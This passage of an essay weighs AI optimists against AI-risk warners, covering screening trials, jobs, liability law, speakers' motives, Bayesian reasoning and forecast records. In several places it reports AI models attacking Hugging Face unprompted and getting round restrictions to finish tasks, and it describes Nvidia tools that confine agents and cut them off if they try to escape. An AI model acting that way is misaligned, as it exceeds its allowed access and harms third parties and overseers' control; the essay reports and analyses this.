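Breast screening provides some of the best evidence for this premise. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to screening in which software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds results from the trial's earlier analyses.

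| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, so an hour of their time covered about 1.8 times as many women. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

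Sánchez describes a similar gain in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors using detection software found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 54.8 percent of patients, compared with 40.4 percent without it. Most of the additional growths were small.

A capable tool doesn't always make its user more capable, though. In another trial in the review, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, and today's models are much stronger. There is also some sign that doctors lose skill when they use AI. In one study, their detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using it routinely, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

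### Work after earlier machines

Andreessen argues that people won't have less work when machines do more of it. The common fear that they will assumes a fixed amount of work to share out, which economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy. In his account, a machine makes a product cheaper, so customers have money left to spend on other things, and companies hire people to make those things. Workers who use machines also produce more, and employers compete for them by paying more. He points out that in late 2019, after two decades of panic about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

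His firm still makes this case. In May 2026 one of its partners, David George, called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy", according to Fortune (2026). The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz argues that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without destroying jobs on a catastrophic scale. In a June 2026 interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), Andreessen discussed why he still expects AI to expand what people can do instead of replacing them.

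Huang separates a job's tasks from its purpose. "The tasks are gonna be automated, but our jobs purpose remain," he said at the G20 meeting. On this view, a radiologist whose software reads the scans still has to diagnose the patient and decide on treatment. Huang was also answering Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who had warned of mass unemployment. Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*, contrasts the two men, and Dagens PS's *Nvidias vd* gives Huang's reasons. He accepts that some jobs will disappear but says that building chip plants and data centers is already creating hundreds of thousands of others, including work for plumbers and electricians. Many of those jobs will end when construction is finished.

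The main objection is that AI can make a worker more productive and later replace them. If AI does a share *a* of a job in almost no time and a person does the rest as before, the person's output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*). Output doubles when AI does half the job, rises tenfold at 90 percent, and rises a hundredfold at 99 percent. At 100 percent the formula breaks down because the job no longer needs the person. A worker whose output has grown every year could therefore lose the job soon after the biggest gain yet.

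Railways increased the demand for horses for decades, because goods still had to be hauled to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s, and by 1960 tractors and trucks had reduced it to about 3 million. People can learn new work, which horses couldn't, and that explains why the pattern Andreessen describes has held so far. That ability would stop protecting them if AI learned the new work as quickly as they did.

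Andreessen welcomes the prospect of machines replacing all existing labour. He writes that prices would fall almost to zero, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet the new demand. But by his own theory, employers pay workers according to the value they add. If AI can do an hour's work for $1, few employers will pay a person $20 for it, however much demand there is. People could still find some work as long as computing power was scarce, but the wage might not support them. Even with almost everything cheap, most people would need an income from something other than work.

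Huang's own forecast creates a similar difficulty. He told the G20 meeting that a company can't just connect to an AI service and wait for productivity to rise, because people have to supply the purpose and context. That is a good reason to expect AI to remain a multiplier for a while. But he also said the world could reach artificial general intelligence within a few years, and such a system could presumably supply the context itself.

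### Specific harms and existing laws

The one danger Andreessen accepts without reservation is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks the law already covers it, since hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are all crimes, and he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal. He also wants defenders to use AI, and he suggests countering faked videos by having people sign genuine ones cryptographically so that anyone can check them.

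Ng reached a similar conclusion when he opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that a sensible law regulates those uses without holding the motor's maker responsible for all of them.

Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang compared AI to cars, which became safer as they became more advanced. He told CBS News that the laws on product liability and unauthorized entry were sufficient.

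The history of cars only partly supports him. In 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The death rate per mile has since fallen by about three-quarters. Engineers invented the improvements, but the law required every carmaker to fit seat belts. Regulators could also learn from each crash because each one killed only a few people.

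Liability law makes companies careful, since they try to avoid damage they expect to pay for. It often works well for ordinary harms, such as a faulty medical device, but it weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to be careful. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance doesn't solve the problem either if, as Anthropic told its investors, the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

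Criminal law is also hard to apply when nobody intended the crime. US law punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. Hugging Face might win damages from OpenAI for negligence, but a prosecutor would have trouble finding a person who meant to attack Hugging Face.

Huang's better answer to such incidents is engineering. On 28 September 2026 Nvidia released a set of tools for controlling AI agents. The set includes OpenShell, which limits the files, networks and passwords an agent can reach, and Sentry, which watches the agent from separate hardware and can cut it off within milliseconds if it tries to escape. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the tools could have stopped the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had used them early in its testing. That is plausible, and most people who warn about AI would want every laboratory to have similar tools. But no existing law requires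 laboratories to use them before an accident.

### Whether the forecasts are unscientific

Andreessen thinks that expecting AI to decide to kill people is a category error. AI is "math – code – computers", he writes, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that it describes AI tutors as "infinitely compassionate" in its opening pages but says a few pages later that AI doesn't want anything. Andreessen could reply that the compassion is a figure of speech. The toaster comparison would still have the same flaw as Richard Seymour's thermostat, since a machine can do harm without wanting anything.

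Andreessen also treats the warnings as the latest in a long series of scares. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic. His source is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper articles that, according to Daily Maverick, includes alarm about typewriters, air travel and, since the 1950s, AI. He grants that some technologies did turn out badly and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern.

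Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, why the Archive leaves those people out. There are clear examples. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and companies went on selling it for another half-century. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, and they later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Nobody can learn how often alarms are false from a collection of only false alarms. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objects to Andreessen's reasoning and complains that much of the essay's answer on extinction is calling the warners a cult.

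A typewriter or a radio does nothing until somebody uses it, and a car does little without a driver, which also weakens the comparison between these older technologies and AI. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In the week of Huang's CBS interview, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Andreessen wrote three years earlier that AI is "controlled by people". These incidents are evidence that the control is incomplete, though they fall far short of extinction.

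Andreessen makes his strongest point when he asks what hypothesis the warners are testing, what would prove them wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was close. No experiment can measure the chance of extinction, and Huang is right that no established science produces a figure of 10 percent. But some parts of the warning can be tested. People who feared AI predicted that capable models would get round restrictions to finish a task, even when their makers didn't want them to. That prediction could have been wrong, but models have now done this. The evidence doesn't yet settle the much bigger claim that they will one day do so on a scale that threatens everybody.

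Like the figures he rejects, Huang's "0% chance" has no scientific support. He offered it as a certainty about a technology that he expects to match human ability within a few years.

### What delay costs

At the G20 meeting Huang compared AI to water, roads and electricity. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* quotes him as saying that being left behind "is the single worst outcome". Delay could harm many people. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. If AI could prevent a tenth of that harm, a year's delay would leave nearly 80,000 more Americans dead or permanently disabled.

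How much we would lose by slowing AI down depends on which systems are slowed. The Swedish researchers began enrolling women in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and their software is a specialised screening tool. Dario Amodei's proposal to pace the most advanced models would leave such tools alone. A more capable chatbot wouldn't have shortened the wait for results either. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026, because the researchers had to follow the women for two years to see which cancers emerged. We would lose more where only the most advanced models can help, perhaps in designing new drugs, and those are the models that most worry the people warning of catastrophe.

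The optimists disagree about China. Andreessen says the greatest risk is that China wins the AI race, because its government would use AI to control its population and would export that system. He wants to take Ronald Reagan's approach to the Cold War, "We win, they lose." Huang opposes American bans on selling technology to China, and told CBS News that China's leaders want their country to prosper just as Americans want theirs to. If Andreessen is right, Huang is asking to sell chips to the opponent. Winning the race would also do little good if the winner couldn't control the AI it had built.

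### Warners who expect the same gains

Amodei made some of the most optimistic predictions about AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI could make progress in biology in five to ten years that would otherwise take 50 to 100. Deaths from cancer might fall by 95 percent or more, and people might eventually live to 150. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was economic growth of 20 percent a year. Amodei sells AI, so he has a reason to make its future sound good, and he acknowledged that such talk can look like propaganda.

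He explained that AI would do this by acting as a scientist, designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out, and that it might find tools as important as gene editing ten times as often. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, so he was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. He also agreed with much of the optimists' complaint that regulators are slow. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and he thought two would arguably have been possible.

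Amodei partly agrees with Andreessen about jobs. He wrote that as long as AI does only 90 percent of a job, people will become more productive and better paid by doing the remaining 10 percent. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that this no longer holds, and that society will then need another way to distribute income. They differ more sharply on war. Andreessen expects AI advisers to reduce deaths in battle by improving commanders' decisions, whereas Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to promote peace, since it can help both sides.

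Amodei said he talks more about AI's dangers than its cures because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the size of the risk depends on what people do about it. He called the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may therefore worry more about extinction than someone who expects little from it. Emily Bender, for example, doubts the industry's claims about what AI can do and also dismisses warnings of extinction.

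In Nvidia's announcement of its safety tools, Huang said the benefits of AI "will only be realized if we solve AI safety." Like Amodei, he expects enormous gains and thinks safety has to come with them. But Huang thinks engineers can solve the problem while the industry goes "as fast as we can", and Amodei thinks they need more time.

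## What a speaker's motive shows about a warning or a reassurance

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei each have a financial interest in being believed. Logic textbooks warn against ignoring a speaker for that reason, but their advice has limits.

### When it is a fallacy to attack the speaker

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a belief by where it came from and not by the reasons for it. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dozing, when he saw a snake biting its own tail. The dream is a poor reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but chemists accept the ring because of their measurements. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it. Even if Amodei had first taken up the fear of AI to impress investors, the fear could still be well founded.

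An attack on a speaker's interests is called a circumstantial ad hominem. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the version in introductory logic books, in which a critic traces an opponent's position to a selfish motive or a dogmatic bias. David Sacks did this when he attributed Anthropic's policy proposals to a strategy of regulatory capture.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on such arguments, called this a "bias" ad hominem. He reserved "circumstantial" for the charge that people's conduct contradicts their words. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers, "But you smoke." The child has good reason to wonder whether the parent means it, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is safe. Vitalik Buterin makes the same kind of charge when he asks about people who expect AI to destroy the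 world and keep building it.

As Scientific American explains, Walton considered such attacks legitimate when the facts about the person are relevant to the conclusion. Hitchcock goes further and denies that there is a distinct ad hominem fallacy at all. The hard part is judging relevance, and Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, adds that unconscious bias can make an attack persuasive even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has heard several times that Jacob Coxon still owns OpenAI shares may take his argument less seriously without deciding to.

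### Checking an argument and taking someone's word

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. If an estate agent tells a buyer that the roof is sound, the buyer should remember that the agent earns a commission. If the agent has the buyer and a builder inspect the roof, the commission no longer matters. Similarly, a lawyer in court may ask an expert witness who is paying the fee, but the fee is no reason to doubt a test result that the other side's chemists can reproduce.

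Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky rely on this distinction on the website for their book. If Anyone Builds It accepts that chief executives' profit motives are slight evidence of how far to trust them, but not much evidence about the danger itself. It asks readers to judge the arguments about how a superhuman AI would behave. This is good advice for readers who can tell whether such an argument is sound, but most people can't. They rely on the judgement of experts, so the experts' motives matter again.

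The estimates of catastrophe rest almost entirely on the speaker's word. Evan Hubinger has published no calculation that would let someone else arrive at 10 percent, and Huang has published none for 0 percent. Other claims are easier to check, but often only a few people can check them. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, makes this point about AI's recent results in code-breaking. Anyone can run some of the attacks in a few hours and see whether they work. With subtler results, an expert may still need to confirm that a computer-checked proof proves the right thing, and the rest of the public then depends on the expert.

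### How much a motive weakens a warning

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a statement should change a belief. The odds after hearing the statement are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning from the head of an AI company. If the company head would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and, because warnings bring money and attention, with probability 0.6 if it were not, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. The warning should then raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

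In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100. The company head would warn in 80 of those, and also in 540 of the 900 where there is no danger. Of the 620 warnings, 80 would be true, so a warning should raise the listener's belief that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

A scientist with nothing to gain might warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. This scientist gives 60 true warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning should raise the belief to 40 percent. The scientist is less likely than the company head to warn of a real danger, but the scientist's warning is much stronger evidence because the scientist rarely warns when there is no danger.

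The table adds two more speakers and assumes that anyone who doesn't warn reassures people instead. All the probabilities are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head who gains from warnings | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Disinterested scientist | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 5% |
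| Someone who pays no attention to the facts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |
| Chip seller who loses from warnings | 0.1 | 0.005 | 69% | 9% |

Even the speaker who ignores the facts leaves the belief at 10 percent rather than lowering it. A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is false than when it is real. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes caused cancer and denied it, so a firm could in principle hide real dangers and boast of imaginary ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in the summer of 2026 that their own models had broken into other people's computers, so they don't fit the tobacco pattern well.

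The chip seller's reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, because the seller would almost certainly have given it whether or not the danger was real. A warning from the chip seller would be far stronger evidence than the scientist's. American courts use a similar idea when they make an exception to the hearsay ban for statements against the speaker's own interest. Warnings from researchers who gave up shares to speak out fall somewhere between the company head's and the chip seller's in strength.

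The fear-mongering charge concerns the third column of the table, the chance that a speaker would warn even if there were no danger. If the company head's figure there were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the warning would raise the belief to 31 percent. The better evidence for the right figure is how often the same people have raised false alarms before, since thinking about share prices cannot establish it.

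### Ten warners with one source

If ten company heads give the warning and each reached the conclusion independently, their ten likelihood ratios of 1.33 multiply to about 18, which raises the belief from 10 percent to 66 percent. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the ten warnings count as one, and the belief should rise only to 13 percent.

Many people who fear AI learned the argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or from Yudkowsky's essays, and some have worked together for more than a decade. The 350 signatures on an extinction statement are therefore far weaker evidence than 350 separate judgements would be. They are still stronger evidence than a single judgement, because a computer scientist who reads Bostrom, looks for mistakes and finds none adds some evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spent their careers building the technology before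 they began to campaign about its dangers, so they could test the argument against what they knew.

The accusers also share sources. Sacks advised President Trump on AI, so the two men's agreement that the warnings are a scheme is hardly independent. Gavin Baker relied on unnamed people for the claim that Amodei expects Anthropic to be the last private company in the world, and the claim reached the public through a podcast that Sacks co-hosts.

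### The accusers' money

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had $130.5 billion in revenue, 88 percent of it from chips and equipment for data centers. A rule that cut those sales by a tenth would have reduced its revenue by more than $11 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lose money if governments slowed the training of large models, whether or not the models are dangerous.

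Sacks was a White House adviser and an investor at the same time. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that removing government obstacles under Sacks could bring companies such as Nvidia as much as $200 billion in new sales. Federal employees can't normally work on matters that affect their own investments, so Sacks needed ethics waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR interview. Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and that the job had cost him money, because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology holdings to take it. Michigan Public's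 *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) includes both the criticism and his reply, and says that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 AI-linked investments.

David Sacks stepped down as White House AI czar in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, The Straits Times reports in *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. In September, when the warnings were at their height, he told CBS News "I think this is becoming a panic," according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at his venture capital firm, Craft, Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*.

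Marc Andreessen's firm manages more than $42 billion and has invested in the model developers xAI and Mistral, according to AI funding weekly report's *Andreessen Horowitz* (2026). Mistral is best known for open-weight models, which strict safety rules might limit. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light federal rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

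Companies that sell AI as a way to save time have a motive to exaggerate how much it saves, and they can do so without lying. Suppose a software company runs 20 small trials of a tool that does nothing, and each trial has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one trial will look like a success, and the company can publish only that one. An outsider who sees only the published trial can't tell it from a real result, but can ask for the results of all 20 trials or for a test by someone who doesn't sell the tool.

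Money explains less than either side suggests. Amodei's and Huang's fortunes both depend on people buying more AI, yet Amodei says that AI might kill everyone and Huang says there is no chance of it. A stake in AI therefore doesn't determine what a person says about it. Ng, who listed the incentives for doom-mongering, also admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

### Alarms that events have tested

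In February 2019 OpenAI refused to release the full version of its model GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing in fluent English, warning that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. The following month OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

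OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm that delayed the model's full release by nine months. GPT-2's writing became incoherent after a few paragraphs. The warning was closer to the truth about the technology, since later models do write a great deal of the world's spam. It was also modest. OpenAI warned of spam and fake news, not extinction, and called the delay an experiment in responsible publication.

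Anthropic's warning about hacking has held up better. When it launched Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it said the model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. Some specialists thought the company was exaggerating, as the title of Computer Weekly's *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems* shows. But in late April Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was saying much the same about advanced AI in general, according to ITPro's *A ‘perfect storm’*. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected AI models specialised for cyberattacks soon, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'*. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced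 Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies share intelligence, so their judgments are not independent of one another, but none of them sells AI.

In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos had found weaknesses in a new digital signature scheme and in a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither weakness affected any system in use. Outsiders could test the weakness in the signature scheme.

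Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that by late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were warning hospitals and water utilities that they had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The signers predicted that such attacks would become more numerous and more complicated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but they gave no number that could prove them wrong. In November the NCSC was still warning that AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure should be expected within two years, so the claim about widespread damage remains open, although the claim about what the models could do has proved right.

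Some of the later evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which reported in September that people working alone could now run hacking campaigns that had once needed a state's backing (Riley, 2026). In the same report, according to Qubit (2026), the company accused people linked to Alibaba of using 151 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. Both claims rest on Anthropic's own records and help its case for tighter limits on China.

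OpenAI's caution at about the same time shows how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour. The company announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Restricting access this way loses some sales for a while, but it also suggests to investors that the product is extremely powerful, so it fits both sincere caution and salesmanship.

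### The forecast about office jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast is about jobs, not catastrophe. In May 2025 he said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later*, a sceptical scorecard from March 2026, rated this unlikely and called such forecasts marketing.

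In 2025, American employers gave AI as a reason for roughly 55,000 layoffs. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* treats these as early support for Amodei's forecast of job losses, but American employers lay off or dismiss about that many people on an ordinary day. Employers also have a motive to blame AI, because a company that hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors that it is adopting AI than admit the mistake. The forecast's shortest timeline, one year, has passed without the jobs disappearing, and its longest runs until 2030.

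His forecasts about software were also too early, but by less. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish complains that he limited the claim to Anthropic when the time ran out. By early 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that AI wrote most of its code, so the forecast was nearly right there but wrong elsewhere. He has since said that AI would do most of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, a deadline that falls in January 2027.

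### The weakness in encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and did not name the algorithms. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

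The public can't check any of this. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, who could only ask people to believe him: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Withholding the details doesn't help a listener decide whether to believe him, because both responsible researchers and someone who was bluffing would do it.

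The government agencies provide better evidence, because they employ cryptographers who can test such a claim. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC's confirmation adds much to the NSA's only if British cryptographers checked the result themselves rather than accepting the NSA's word.

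The agencies have an interest too. They have urged organisations for years to replace old encryption, and a frightening discovery helps them make that case. Whitehouse used the news to insist that the deadlines "aren't optional". But the NCSC did not exaggerate the danger. In the NCSC statement, its chief, Richard Horne, advised most users to take a measured approach. Whitehouse called the existing timetable sufficient and said the discovery broadly matched scenarios the agency had considered, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

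OpenAI and Anthropic also moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive. Two rivals and two intelligence agencies would be very unlikely to agree on a mathematical claim that any of their experts could expose as false. This alarm was almost certainly genuine, even though the companies raising it benefit from appearing powerful.

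### Eighteen months of forecasts

A few well-known alarms can mislead, because people remember the ones that suit them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compares many forecasts about AI with what happened over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to eighteen would have forecast well.

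| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
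| First solution by AI of a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and he was marking some of his own forecasts. He acknowledges, though, that two of his formal forecasts missed, both because AI moved much faster than he had expected, and that his guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in 2025 the median forecast was about right on most of the tests it examined but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking, the ability on which Anthropic's warnings attracted the most suspicion.

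One of the most accurate forecasts came from people who warn of catastrophe. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast and may kill everyone. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

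This record weakens the charge of fear-mongering about what AI will be able to do, because people who dismissed the companies' predictions as hype were wrong more often than the companies. But Todd notes that large effects on employment and economic output have not appeared, and GPT-2 did not fill the world with fake news. Anyone who warns that AI will kill everyone is predicting both that it will become extremely capable and that people will fail to control it, and the record so far supports the first prediction much better than the second.

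Waiting will do little to settle the disagreement between Hubinger and Huang. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent over a decade, spread evenly, each year has about a 99 percent chance of passing without it. If Huang is right, that chance is 100 percent. A year without extinction therefore favours Huang by a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which is almost no evidence against Hubinger. Forecasts of smaller events would test them sooner. Each could predict, for example, how many times in 2027 an AI model will break into a computer system that nobody told it to attack, and whether Nvidia's new safety tools will have stopped such break-ins.

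## How large AI's productivity gains are

The optimists' case depends on forecasts too, because it assumes that AI will greatly increase what people produce. Most economists who have estimated the increase use the same formula, yet two of the best-known estimates differ by a factor of 27.

### The formula and its two inputs

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly:

share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

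Suppose a law firm spends 5 percent of its budget on summarising documents, and AI cuts that cost by a fifth. The firm saves 1 percent of its budget, so it can do the same work with 1 percent fewer resources. Economists apply this arithmetic to a whole country and call it Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. The theorem works best for fairly small changes in competitive markets.

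*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much AI will raise productivity in the United States over ten years. It starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks and assumes that companies would find it worth paying for on 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early trials suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the saving on the whole task is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade.

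In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) assumed instead that AI would make cognitive workers, who mostly handle information, 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so this would raise productivity across the economy by 18 percent "over a decade or two".

The table shows what happens when the two sides swap inputs.

| | Saving of 14.4% | Saving of 30% |
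|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of the economy affected | 0.66% | 1.4% |
| 60% of the economy affected | 8.6% | 18% |

Most of the gap comes from the share of tasks. Using the larger share multiplies Acemoglu's estimate by 13, while using the larger saving doubles it. The difference in savings is also smaller than it looks, because Acemoglu's figure counts only the labour part of the cost. A worker who needs 27 percent less time for each task can do 37 percent more tasks in an hour, so Acemoglu, if anything, assumes a larger gain for the people who use AI.

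The 23 percent is the input most likely to be out of date, because it comes from a study of what companies would pay for systems that recognise images, and AI has become much cheaper to run since then. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient every year. If companies used AI on every task in Acemoglu's original 20 percent, his formula would give 2.9 percent. Baily and colleagues err in the other direction by assuming, in what they present as an illustration, that every surgeon, teacher and judge gets the full 30 percent.

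Other estimates mostly lie between these two. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year from the task formula, depending on its inputs, and 0.8 to 1.3 by assuming that AI would repeat the effects of earlier technological revolutions. The estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, is closer to Acemoglu's. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP but would bring a gain of only 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

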